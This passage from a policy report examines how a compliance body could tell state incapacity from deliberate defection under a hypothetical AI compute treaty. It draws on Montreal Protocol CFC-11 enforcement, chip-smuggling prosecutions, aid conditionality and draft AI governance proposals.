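A government that expects training for its officials if it looks weak and penalties if it looks defiant has a reason to look weak. *Feigned incapacity* is a claim of incapacity by a state that could comply. Northland would be feigning if its ministers blamed a private laboratory for the undeclared run and said that no official had the power to inspect it, when officials did have that power. *Deliberate laxity* is a state's choice to stay too weak to enforce the agreement, so its claim of incapacity can be true. Hostland's president, for example, could keep the ministry at three officials because the data centers bring in money, and then truthfully say that three people can't trace shell companies.

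Feigned incapacity and deliberate laxity both let a state keep what it gains from the violation, whether that is an AI model or the taxes from a busy data center. Other governments blame a company or a staff shortage instead of the state's leaders, and may even send aid. In the model of effort, Northland valued its training run at 200 and expected a penalty of 50, for a net value of 150. If a convincing plea of weakness cut the expected penalty to 5 and brought 20 in aid, the net value would rise to 215.

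A government feigning incapacity has to hide an ability that inspectors may come across in another agency. If the government is instead deliberately lax, there is no hidden ability to find, and the evidence against it lies in its decisions, such as who asked for more inspectors and who refused.

Most underfunded regulators are probably neither feigning incapacity nor deliberately lax. A finance ministry might cut every agency's budget by a fifth, costing the data-center office its only engineer, without anyone considering the treaty. Before calling such a shortage deliberate, a compliance body would want some sign that the leadership understood how losing the engineer would affect enforcement and preferred that outcome. A cabinet paper warning that large runs would go undetected would be good evidence, especially if the cabinet rejected a request for inspectors a week after a data-center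 owner complained about them, but few governments would hand over such a paper. The innocent explanation also becomes less plausible over time, because a government that has received three written warnings can't say that nobody thought of the problem.

### The return of a banned chemical

Members of the Montreal Protocol had to consider laxity in 2018, when CFC-11 seemed to be back in production. The protocol had required all countries to stop making this ozone-destroying chemical by 2010. Manufacturers once used it to blow the bubbles in insulating foam, and old foam still leaks it. As that stock ran down, the amount in the air should have fallen faster each year.

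Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than before. It dropped by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Slower destruction of the gas in the upper atmosphere could also have caused this, so they looked for other signs of new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which fits a new source in the north. After 2012, autumn air rich in CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii also began to contain high levels of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia.

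In a simple model of the atmosphere, annual CFC-11 emissions rose by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from about 54,000. More detailed simulations suggested that changes in air circulation could account for up to half of the increase. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak about twice as fast as it did 15 years earlier. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

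The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then looked for the makers by buying chemicals online, testing them and talking to the sellers. Its *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China* describes evidence from 18 companies in 10 provinces. The companies' motive seems to have been price. Shiming Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, reports the group's explanation that stricter building standards and the phase-out of the legal substitute had made it expensive, so foam makers quietly went back to CFC-11.

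A year later, Matt Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to narrow down the location. According to Hou (2019), in *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances*, they estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and they traced the increase mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. The increase in eastern China was roughly 40–60% of the global rise.

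### China's response

Officials at China's environment ministry at first denied that their regulation and monitoring were ineffective, Dialogue Earth reported. At a treaty meeting in July 2018, the Chinese delegation condemned the campaigners' report as baseless, though it also said that inspectors had followed up on every company named. By November the delegation had admitted that China's system for monitoring ozone-depleting substances was "extremely weak". But in May 2019, after the article by Rigby and colleagues, a center under the ministry told Hou that significant use of CFC-11 in China was "impossible". A government feigning incapacity would probably have claimed it sooner and more consistently.

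China's enforcement was more consistent than its statements. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), China's own account to the other members, lists three illegal factories that the authorities destroyed, one of them behind a seafood workshop. Inspectors visited 1,172 companies in autumn 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan. They visited another 656 the next summer. The ministry gave the provinces 30 portable detectors, trained 370 local officers and stationed inspectors at all 16 plants that produce carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11.

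CFC-11 emissions from eastern China also fell. By 2019 they were about 5,000 tonnes a year, some 10,000 less than in 2014–2017 and slightly less than before the rise began. Reductions there probably made up about 60% of the global decline, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*. Yang credits the inspections, but the timing doesn't fit perfectly. Carbon tetrachloride emissions in the region dropped one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, so production may have started to fall in 2017, before anyone had publicly accused China.

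### What the air could not show

The measurements showed clearly that somebody had broken the rule, and fairly clearly where. The stations in South Korea and Japan receive air from eastern China but little from the rest of the country. Yang notes that few stations cover Africa, South America or the rest of Asia, so the remainder of the global rise has no identified source.

Atmospheric measurements were less useful for estimating how much CFC-11 the factories had made. Most CFC-11 stays in the foam for decades, and the measurements detect only what escapes. The amount trapped in eastern China's buildings and appliances may have grown by as much as 112,000 tonnes, many times the extra emissions of any one year.

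The measurements could not show whether the government had tolerated the production. The foam would have leaked at the same rate whether Beijing knew nothing, local officials were protecting the factories, or ministers had read about them and done nothing. Members needed evidence from people and files to choose between these explanations.

Some of that evidence suggests tolerance, at least locally. According to Cooling Post, a company representative told the campaigners that local officers phoned him before inspections so that he could shut his factory. He thought he was talking to a customer and may have been boasting. China Daily gives official figures of 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018, with 84 tonnes seized. The authorities therefore knew of some illegal trade, although 14 cases in eight years needn't have revealed a whole industry. Two of the three destroyed factories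 held about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 in total, and none was found at the third. Stock found on one day doesn't show how much a factory makes in a year, but the Environmental Investigation Agency argued that the known sites could not account for production on the estimated scale.

The case for incapacity rests on how the industry works. About 50 companies legally produce ozone-depleting chemicals in China, and inspectors visit them often, but foam makers are small and very numerous. Their suppliers had mixed the CFC-11 into a blended liquid, so inspectors had to test the liquid to find it. Yang explains that they had neither the equipment nor a procedure for this because nobody expected the chemical to come back.

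The most plausible reading is that the ministry really did not know about much of the trade and that some local officers helped keep it uninformed. But China could easily have afforded the detectors years earlier, so it was unprepared rather than incapable. No public evidence shows that the leadership left inspectors without detectors in order to get around the protocol. Once scientists had published the measurements, continued ignorance would have been much harder to excuse. Yang notes that the protocol's members never formally attributed the emissions to China or penalized it.

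A second gap between reported and actual emissions has since appeared, this time for the gas HFC-23. IGSD (2024), an environmental policy institute, cites a calculation by the protocol's scientific panel that unreported Chinese emissions made up 18–55% of the global gap in 2015–2022. HFC-23 is a by-product of large chemical plants, not backyard workshops, so the excuse that inspectors can't watch thousands of small firms would be weaker. However, China accepted the protocol's rules on HFC-23 only in 2021, so most of the gap arose before those rules applied to it.

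### AI chips that pass through third countries

An undeclared training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere, so the nearest equivalent to a global measurement is a comparison between the number of advanced chips that manufacturers have sold and the number that buyers can account for. The United States has required licences for exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and traders have evaded the rule by shipping through other countries. Typically, a company in Southeast Asia orders servers, tells the supplier that it will use them itself, and then sends them to China.

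These controls are American law and impose no treaty duties on Malaysia or Singapore, so neither government can be called lax in meeting such duties. Their conduct is still a useful comparison because both governments learned that private companies were using their territory in this way, benefited from the wider trade, and had to decide what to do.

Singapore's purchases looked suspicious because customers there accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, which implied far more chips than a city of six million people could use. In February 2025 the government replied that chips physically delivered to Singapore represented less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, because many companies pay through an office there and take delivery elsewhere. It added that it had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but would not tolerate companies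 using their links with Singapore to evade them. Later that month its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who the final users would be. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and a Singaporean minister said he didn't know for certain whether they had stayed there.

The government seems to have had both the ability and some will to act. The police could bring charges without a special export law because ordinary fraud law covered the alleged lie. Like the CFC-11 measurements, the 18% figure gave investigators a reason to look but did not show what the government knew.

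Malaysia's response is harder to interpret. In July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips would need a permit. The rule requires 30 days' notice if the exporter knows or reasonably suspects that somebody will misuse the chips, which a smuggler is unlikely to report. The rule also doesn't cover chips that stay in a Malaysian data center and serve a foreign customer over a network, which is the situation in Hostland. The ministry described the permit as a way to close a gap while it considered stricter listing. A willing government with an incomplete law might start this way, but so might a lax one that wanted to appear active. The number of permits it refused and investigations it opened would be better evidence than the announcement.

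American court cases show how much a host government could miss. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, over about $2.5 billion in server sales to a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that the group diverted many of the servers to China and set out dummy machines to deceive inspectors. Neither case charges a government. If the New York allegations are true, even an honest inspector who counted the machines could have reported that everything was in order.

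### Offering help as a test

A compliance body can rarely see whether a government is feigning incapacity, but it can make an offer that would appeal only to a state that really lacks capacity. Economists call this *screening*. The body could offer free engineers, software and legal drafting, on the condition that the engineers see the customer records and the sites connected with the suspected training run. A state that needs the engineers and has nothing to hide has good reason to accept, while a state that is pretending has little use for them and risks being exposed by what they find.

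Let *h* be the value of the help to the state, *s* the cost of letting outsiders see its unrelated secrets, and *x* the loss it expects if access exposes a violation its leaders are hiding. Refusing costs *r*, because the body would stop giving the state the benefit of the doubt. The state accepts if

*h* − *s* − *x* > −*r*.

The table uses invented values in which *r* is 10 and a pretender loses 200 if inspectors expose it. Strong access has a 60% chance of exposing the violation, so *x* is 120. Weak access has a 5% chance, so *x* is 10.

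| Offer | State | *h* | *s* | *x* | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong access, secrets protected | Incapable | 30 | 5 | 0 | 25 | −10 | Accepts |
| | Pretender | 10 | 5 | 120 | −115 | −10 | Refuses |
| Weak access, secrets protected | Incapable | 30 | 5 | 0 | 25 | −10 | Accepts |
| | Pretender | 10 | 5 | 10 | −5 | −10 | Accepts |
| Strong access, secrets exposed | Incapable | 30 | 60 | 0 | −30 | −10 | Refuses |
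| | Pretender | 10 | 60 | 120 | −170 | −10 | Refuses |

Only the first offer distinguishes the incapable state from the pretender. Under the second, the pretender could accept the help, sit through the training and look cooperative if the visitors see only a conference room and a register, or if the government has a month to prepare the building. Under the third, the incapable state would rather fail without help than open its files, so the compliance body can't tell from a refusal which kind of state it is dealing with.

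The body could also change the penalty for refusing. If *r* rose to 50 under the third offer, the incapable state would accept and the pretender would still refuse. At 200 both would accept, so their answers would no longer distinguish them, but the body would get an inspection with a 60% chance of finding the violation, which may be worth more. But some honest states have secrets worth more to them than 60, and a high penalty would punish them for valuing those secrets.

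The value of the test depends partly on what the engineers ask to see. If Northland blamed a private laboratory for the run and the offer covered only that laboratory, Northland's ministers could accept with little risk, because the chips are on an army base. The engineers would need to see whatever had raised the suspicion, such as the invoices for the 30,000 chips and the place where the supplier delivered them. If nobody had found any sign of the run, Northland would have no reason to plead incapacity, and the test would never begin.

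The test also works less well against laxity than against pretence. Hostland's president might welcome the engineers, thank the compliance body in public and make sure that nobody ever uses their software. He would lose little by accepting the help as long as the officials stayed idle. The body should therefore check what happens after the training ends. If the newly trained officials can obtain customer records but haven't asked for any three months later, somebody has probably told them not to.

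China's openness after 2018 was partly of this kind. It invited foreign guests, including the campaigners who had accused it, to an event in Shandong, where some saw the carbon tetrachloride monitoring system and visited chemical plants. This was more than many governments would have done. But China chose the plants, and the illegal production had taken place in hidden workshops that guests were unlikely to see.

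### Honest reasons to refuse

Many honest governments would object to an offer like this. A data center may hold hospital, bank and military logistics records alongside the suspicious account. A parliament may resent foreigners entering private buildings in the name of assistance. The engineers provided for free may also work for a foreign intelligence service, which a small state might find hard to find out.

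Each objection calls for a different change. To address the objection about secrecy, the compliance body could ask narrow questions instead of copying files. In Hostland, the engineers would need the payment details, rental dates and chip counts for two accounts, and the data center's own staff could extract them while the engineers watched. Nobody would have to see another customer's data, and the records could stay in the country.

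A government worried about its sovereignty could have its own officials carry out the search, with the engineers as advisers. It might also accept the offer more readily if every member with large data centers received the same one on a fixed schedule, since accepting would then not look like an admission. But routine visits would reveal less about any single state, because a government could plan for the date, so the body would still need to be able to make an extra offer at short notice.

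Fear of spying is harder to remove. The state could choose engineers from a list of neutral countries and reject a few names without giving a reason. Rejections would need a limit, because a government could otherwise keep refusing experts until the run had ended. Syria refused a visa to the chemical inspectors' lead expert, which shows how useful an unlimited veto could be. The state could also buy the equipment itself from an approved list, so it wouldn't have to trust a foreign device inside its data center.

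These changes are all meant to reduce the model's *s* without reducing *x*. Narrow questions about the suspicious accounts do that because they protect the hospital's files but still expose the customer. Letting the government choose the day or the room would lower both *s* and *x*, so the pretender would start to accept. The alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case are a good reason to check serial numbers and switch the machines on rather than count them.

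If a state still refuses, the compliance body could ask it to write its own version of the offer. A government that fears spies will usually know roughly whom it would trust and what it could show them. Hostland might accept engineers from Finland but not from a neighbour, and only at night, when the bank's systems are idle. If a government rejects every draft and proposes nothing, yet asks for the money to continue, that is much better evidence of bad faith than its first refusal was.

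## Compliance funds: moral hazard and conditions on aid

A state that really needs help to comply may still be slow to do so, because the help stops once it complies. This is a form of *moral hazard*, the incentive to remain noncompliant, or to take less care, because someone else bears the cost. The usual remedy is *conditionality*, making aid depend on verified steps by the recipient. Since 1991, the members of the Montreal Protocol have tried to balance aid and conditions through its Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer or warm the climate.

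### How the Multilateral Fund pays

Industrialised members pay into the Fund roughly in proportion to their UN dues, and no country's share can exceed 22%. The money covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the cost of complying beyond what the recipient would have spent anyway. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) lists costs that members have agreed to count, such as converting factories, buying patents, training staff and retiring equipment early. If a refrigerator maker needs a $300,000 machine that works without CFCs, and would soon have spent $200,000 on an ordinary one, the incremental cost is $100,000.

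A grant that covers only the extra cost of compliance limits moral hazard, because the recipient makes no profit from it. But nobody can observe what a factory would have spent without the grant, and its owner has a reason to understate that amount.

A government prepares its plan with a UN agency or the World Bank. The Fund's staff check the costs against guidelines, many of which set a price per kilogram of chemical eliminated. An Executive Committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from industrialised ones then decides whether to approve the plan. At its July 2026 meeting, the committee approved 149 projects and activities worth about $111 million, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

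For large programs, the Executive Committee signs a multi-year agreement that limits a country's total consumption (production plus imports, minus exports) each year. It releases the next instalment of funding once the country has met its limits, usually after an independent check, and has reported on its work. In one agreement from UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, a country promises to cut its consumption of one group of chemicals to 16,978.9 tonnes, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, by January 2015. Under the agreement, it also gives up the right to request more money for consumption above the final limit.

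The agreements also let the Executive Committee deduct a set sum for each kilogram by which a country exceeds its limit. At $100 per kilogram, a country that went five tonnes over could lose $500,000. In plans for servicing refrigerators and air conditioners, the Committee asks agencies to hold back a tenth of the money until the final year.

By the end of 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, which had approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries and completed 86% of them, according to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

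Donors have become less generous, though. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new money (allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*). The previous three-year budget was $965 million, with $525.6 million in new contributions. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which exposed the illegal CFC-11 trade, estimated that countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion (KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026)). If that estimate is even roughly right, some recipients will miss targets because they didn't get money they had reason to expect, and it would be hard to call this defection.

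### The Implementation Committee

A separate body of ten elected members, the Implementation Committee, examines suspected breaches. Another member or the treaty's secretariat can refer a case, and a state can report itself if it can't fully comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts". A state that reports itself must explain the circumstances it thinks caused the breach. The Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998) requires the committee to identify the facts and "possible causes" of a case as best it can. Kyoto's enforcement branch, by contrast, could suspend Greece without asking why its inventory had failed. But the Implementation Committee can visit a country only by invitation, and it can only recommend measures to the yearly meeting of all members.

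The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* has three levels. The meeting can give assistance, such as money, training or help with collecting data; issue a caution; or suspend specific rights and privileges under the protocol, including those concerning trade, technology transfer and access to funding. The list does not tie any level to a cause, so members can offer help while they are still unsure why a state has failed to comply. Members still use the procedure, and adopted nine of the Implementation Committee's proposed decisions in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

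*The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) examines what the Implementation Committee achieved in its first five years. Most of its early cases concerned countries that hadn't reported how much of the ozone-depleting chemicals they used. On 16 occasions, the committee invited the worst offenders to explain themselves. Four didn't cooperate, but half of those questioned brought figures to the meeting or sent them shortly before. Victor thinks that grants for collecting data did more than the questioning.

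Mauritania still reported nothing, and the Implementation Committee recommended withdrawing its status as a developing country under the protocol, which would have ended its funding. Mauritania submitted its figures within days. A country unable to count its chemicals could hardly have learned to do so in a week, so the threat changed Mauritania's behavior and also suggested that it could probably have reported earlier. But members could submit estimates, and an official worried about losing funding could produce one quickly without knowing much.

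### Aid to the former Soviet states

The protocol required industrialised countries to stop consuming CFCs by January 1996. In 1995 Russia, speaking also for Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, asked for five more years. Their economies were in turmoil after the end of communism, but they didn't count as developing countries, so they couldn't draw on the Multilateral Fund.

The Implementation Committee treated the request as a self-report by five states and divided it into separate cases. Poland and Bulgaria might still comply on time. The other three had to submit plans for reaching compliance, and the committee sent all three back, asking for more technical detail and a clearer political commitment. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, had agreed to pay only for plans that the committee approved.

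The condition quickly improved Russia's reporting, which required no new factories. Russia had ignored repeated requests for basic consumption data, even for estimates, until it needed the data to get its plan approved. It then supplied them in full. Russia was evidently able to report its consumption, even though it couldn't easily pay to convert its industry.

Russia was less cooperative about exports. Belarus and Ukraine, which made none of the chemicals, agreed to stop exporting them. Russia insisted on selling to developing countries, which the protocol allowed. The final decision banned resale through other former Soviet states but did not clearly ban direct sales. A state can lack the money to meet one obligation and also be unwilling to give up income to meet another.

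Victor reports that Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed about half of the $119 million in contributions then unpaid to the Multilateral Fund. Members quietly left the debt out of the talks, and Victor suggests that raising it might have deterred the three from reporting their own noncompliance. Russia closed its CFC factories in December 2000, after the World Bank and donor governments had arranged to compensate the producers. In effect, it got the five years it had asked for, but with funding and regular reviews. Part of the fall in Russian CFC consumption would have happened anyway because the economy had shrunk.

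### Credits for destroying HFC-23

The Kyoto Protocol shows what can happen when payment far exceeds cost. Its Clean Development Mechanism gave projects in developing countries one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, they kept out of the atmosphere. Industrialised countries could buy the credits and use them to help meet their own emissions limits. Some of the most profitable projects burned HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22.

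Under Kyoto's rules, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a plant produced 30 kilograms of HFC-23 waste with each tonne of refrigerant, that waste was worth 351 credits, or €3,510 at an assumed €10 per credit. Michael Wara estimated in *Nature* in 2007 that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. He also put the value of the expected credits at up to €4.7 billion, for a cleanup that would cost less than €100 million.

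The officials who wrote the rules saw the danger, so they admitted only existing plants and capped both the production and the rate of waste that could earn credits. Plants seem to have adjusted to the caps. Lambert Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) found that plants generated significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. Their refrigerant production also appeared to follow the crediting rules. In 2015 Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported that Russian plants in a related Kyoto scheme had raised their waste to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the increase.

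Technical problems could explain a high rate of waste at one plant, but they wouldn't normally start and stop with the crediting period. The evidence for changed behavior is fairly strong, though it comes from only a few plants. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013. The Multilateral Fund now supports the destruction of HFC-23 in countries such as Argentina and Mexico. It bases its grants on the cost of destruction, so a plant has much less to gain from making more of the gas.

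### Three incentive problems

Aid can tempt a state to stay noncompliant, to exaggerate the size of its problem, or to spend the money on something else. These risks need different safeguards, because a rule that prevents one may not prevent the others.

A state stays noncompliant to keep receiving aid if its leaders value the aid more than compliance. Their motive depends largely on the form of the aid. A president who can direct a cash grant to his friends has a reason to keep the money coming. He has little reason to prolong the work of a foreign engineer who spends six months repairing a register, because he gains little from it except the repaired register.

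When the size of a grant depends on a *baseline*, the starting level from which donors measure progress, a country can get more money by exaggerating that level. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the HFC consumption that can still attract funding is a country's starting point minus the amount the Multilateral Fund has already paid to remove. Most developing countries also got a limit based partly on their average HFC consumption in 2020–2022, under a formula governments had agreed on in 2016. A country that imported an extra 300 tonnes in one of those years would have raised its baseline by 100 tonnes.

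HFC consumption and production in developing countries began to fall in 2023, just after the baseline years ended, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The timing is consistent with some countries having inflated their baselines, but it is weak evidence because importers may have been preparing for a freeze due to start in 2024.

States sometimes benefit from reporting lower figures. In 1995 Kuwait and Lebanon were above the limit on consumption per person that countries must stay under to get aid and easier deadlines. Kuwait then found a typing error in its figures and Lebanon disputed the population estimate, which put both back under the limit. Both corrections may have been right, but an AI fund would still do well to set baselines from records that the recipient doesn't control, and from years before anyone had proposed the fund.

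Aid can be diverted without anything going missing, and often is. For example, donors might pay for ten inspectors, and the finance ministry might then transfer the ten already on its payroll to the tax office. This matters less to the Multilateral Fund than to most donors, because a country that has verifiably stopped using a chemical has done what the fund paid it to do. Verifying that nobody has trained an undeclared model is much harder, so an AI fund would have to monitor spending more closely. It could require Hostland to keep paying for its original three officials.

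### An end date and payment on results

Suppose a state receives 10 units of aid a year while it is deficient and would gain 6 a year from complying, for instance because foreign companies would trust its data centers. If the aid stops when it complies, complying leaves it 4 units a year worse off. The table shows its total gains over ten years under four arrangements, assuming that the aid is worth its full value to the leaders and that they could comply at any time.

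| Arrangement | Never complies | Complies from year 4 | Complies from year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a year while deficient, with no end date | 100 | 72 | 60 |
| 10 a year while deficient, for the first three years only | 30 | 72 | 60 |
| 10 for each year of verified compliance, first three years only | 0 | 42 | 90 |
| 4 a year in advance and 6 for verified compliance, first three years only | 12 | 54 | 90 |

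If aid has no end date, the state does best by never complying. A fixed end date eventually makes compliance worthwhile, but the state still gains by waiting until the aid runs out. Paying aid on results removes the reason to wait.

The last two arrangements pay the same total to a state that can comply from the start, but their effects on Hostland are very different. If Hostland needs two years and 4 units a year to build an inspectorate, payment purely on results would require it to raise 8 units itself before it earned anything. The advance covers that cost. A state that could have complied all along can pocket the advance, 12 units over the three years, and donors may have to accept that to reach the states that couldn't.

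The end date also has to be believable. Donors who fear an undeclared run in Hostland more than they mind paying will be tempted to extend the aid, and Hostland's leaders may guess this. One way to make the end date more credible is to have another source of money ready to replace the aid, such as a fee on chip rentals. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, the customer's 30,000 chips cost about $173 million to rent for 120 days. A 1% fee would have raised $1.7 million, more than three times the $480,000 a year needed to employ a dozen inspectors at $40,000 each.

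### What strict conditions cost

Conditions on aid favour states that can already meet them, so the states that most need the money may be the most likely to lose it. A government with good accountants will document every step, while one with only three officials on the task may lose its next instalment because nobody had time to write the report.

The Multilateral Fund avoids some of this by paying for the first steps. It supports national ozone offices and has given grants for collecting the data that later grants require. In the 1990s countries had a year or two to supply their baseline data before they risked losing funds. Even so, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel counts three countries whose plans for phasing out HCFCs were cancelled. Plans fail for many reasons, but these countries must still finish the phase-out, even though the money has gone.

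Paying by the tonne also sends most of the money to large users. Of the grants that the Fund breaks down by type of country, $350 million has gone to countries with low consumption and $3.7 billion to the rest. This makes sense when the damage depends on the tonnage. In an AI fund, paying by the chip would favor countries with enormous data centers, although a country with two sites may need much the same law, register and training as one with twenty.

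Victor calls conditionality a blunt instrument. It doesn't affect states that don't take the money, and it is poorly suited to governments that try in good faith to comply but run into trouble. He also warns that tight conditions could lead to the distrust and evasion that accompanied them at the International Monetary Fund. Many developing countries joined the protocol because of its aid and its trade sanctions against outsiders, so cutting off the aid could lead some of them to keep using the chemicals outside the treaty. If donors cut off aid to Hostland, its two data centers would keep operating with fewer people watching them.

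### Aid for Hostland

An AI fund would probably want to pay for tests of Hostland's abilities. For example, the compliance body could rent chips through two shell companies of its own and see whether Hostland's officials connect the accounts. Paying by the number of undeclared runs the officials catch would repeat the mistake of the HFC-23 credits, because they would earn more if more customers broke the rule. They might even let a run start so that they could stop it.

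All four kinds of aid in the table would help Hostland. They could also help a less honest government hide computing.

| Aid | Result to pay for | How a state could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Training inspectors | They spot false entries planted in a sample log | Officials learn what inspectors look for and coach a favored company |
| Customer checks | They trace the test accounts within a week | A ministry sees which customers look suspicious and warns one of them |
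| Chip register | It matches sellers' records and a surprise count | Whoever holds the only copy deletes a site |
| Shared monitoring | Officials answer alerts on time | A government learns how small a site must be to escape notice |

The risk depends on who receives the aid. Hostland has no AI program to hide, so a course on reading chip logs would do little harm there unless the president wanted to protect a customer. The same course could teach Northland's engineers a lot about disguising a run. The fund should not pay for chips, generators or cooling equipment, which a government could move to a hidden site. Hostland's foreign-owned data centers can pay for their own customer checks. The ozone panel's estimates set a precedent for this by deducting 15% from manufacturing costs for foreign ownership.

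Simple precautions would deal with most of the other risks. A second copy of the register kept abroad would reveal any deletion. The monitoring center could alert Hostland to a particular building without disclosing the smallest site the center can detect.

Shared monitoring is probably the safest of the four to fund, because it doesn't depend on the recipient's willingness to comply. In July 2026 the Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects to measure controlled gases in regions with too few stations. The AI equivalent might be a center, run by several countries, that compares chip deliveries, power use and satellite images. Even if Hostland's president stopped his new inspectors from inspecting, the center would still alert every member.

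## Who would make the diagnosis, and by what procedure

Before a fund could train Hostland's inspectors, someone would have to decide that Hostland needed help rather than a penalty. No international body has that job today. Two groups of researchers have designed institutions that could do it, though neither group's main aim was to tell incapacity from defection.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. To be certified, a country would need both the agreed laws and the capacity to enforce them. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries.

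These rules would probably have exposed Hostland's customer. Data centers above a certain size, for example 1,000 AI chips, would need a licence and have to report customers who train frontier models. Trager and colleagues suggest regulating models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. Each of Hostland's data centers did about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the customer's work, 60 times that threshold. To stay below it, the customer would have had to divide its run among about 120 data centers instead of two.

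Hostland has neither the law nor the staff, so it would fail the assessment and lose trade whatever the reason for its weakness. But the proposal offers such states two kinds of help. If a government asked, the organization could monitor the country's companies itself and leave the government to impose the penalties. It could also lend experts and find partners to help build a regulator. Civil aviation provides a precedent. After the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave training there, and Kyrgyzstan also received donated courses in France, Britain and Singapore.

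The monitoring service might suit Hostland better than training, because it could start before the ministry had hired anyone. Offering it would also help reveal the government's intentions, since a state that had no regulator and turned down free monitoring would have to explain what it planned to do instead. But Hostland's complicit president could accept the service, read its report on the customer and punish nobody. Trager and colleagues partly cover this case by counting a state as fully compliant only if the monitoring is credibly linked to the state's own enforcement.

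Northland would find certification easy. The organization would leave the oversight of leading AI companies to their own governments, because foreign inspectors might learn trade secrets, so Northland's regulator would supply much of the evidence for Northland's certificate. The proposal also excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military ones, so Northland could keep its certificate while the run continued on the army base. Trager and colleagues chose to start with civilian AI because private companies do most frontier development and arms control is slow, and that order seems sensible.

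### A draft treaty with deadlines in days

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft treaty that would cover the army base. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. An Executive Council would make political decisions, and a Coalition Technical Body would track chips and coordinate inspections.

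Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents, place it in a declared facility and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab.

Many honest governments would miss this deadline. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues give their own timetable for registering clusters:

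| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Expected registration | Time such a cluster needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

A state that followed this timetable exactly would be in breach from day 121. The last column suggests that a compliance body could be more patient about small sites than large ones. If Hostland overlooked a university server room with 24 chips, those chips would need about 16 months to reach the banned amount. Its two large data centers could reach it in less than a day, and they are easy to find, so Hostland would have little excuse for failing to register them. Scher and colleagues consider staggered deadlines in their commentary, but worry that these would give states more chances to hide chips.

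Under Article XI, any party that suspects another of a breach can raise a concern, and the suspected party must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled this step, allows up to 10 days for clarification. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Executive Council to examine it or to approve a challenge inspection. The suspected state then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and both it and the accuser must approve the inspection team.

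If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or make the state give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend *protective actions*, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Protective actions must be necessary and proportionate, and a state that takes one must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. Article XI sets no standard of proof for the Council's finding and doesn't require the Council to consider why the breach happened.

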